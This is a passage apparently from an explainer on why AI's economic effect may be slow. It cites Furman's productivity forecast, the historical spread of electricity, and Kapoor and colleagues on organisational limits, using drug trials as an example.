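Slow adoption is a simpler explanation. Furman told Yicai that perhaps a tenth of companies have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most have not used it on a large scale, and others are less productive for now because they hired people to experiment with it. Furman expects US productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to 10%.

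Earlier technologies also spread slowly. Inference Magazine notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920. AI is spreading faster than that, and AI agents may be able to do some of the reorganising themselves. A forecaster should still allow several years between when chips could run a given number of AI workers and when companies have found work for them.

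The length of that delay isn't fixed. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effect more than its abilities do, but they object to ending the discussion there. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. If regulators found safe ways to replace part of a trial with computer simulations, the same number of AI workers, running on the same number of chips, would produce more approved drugs.
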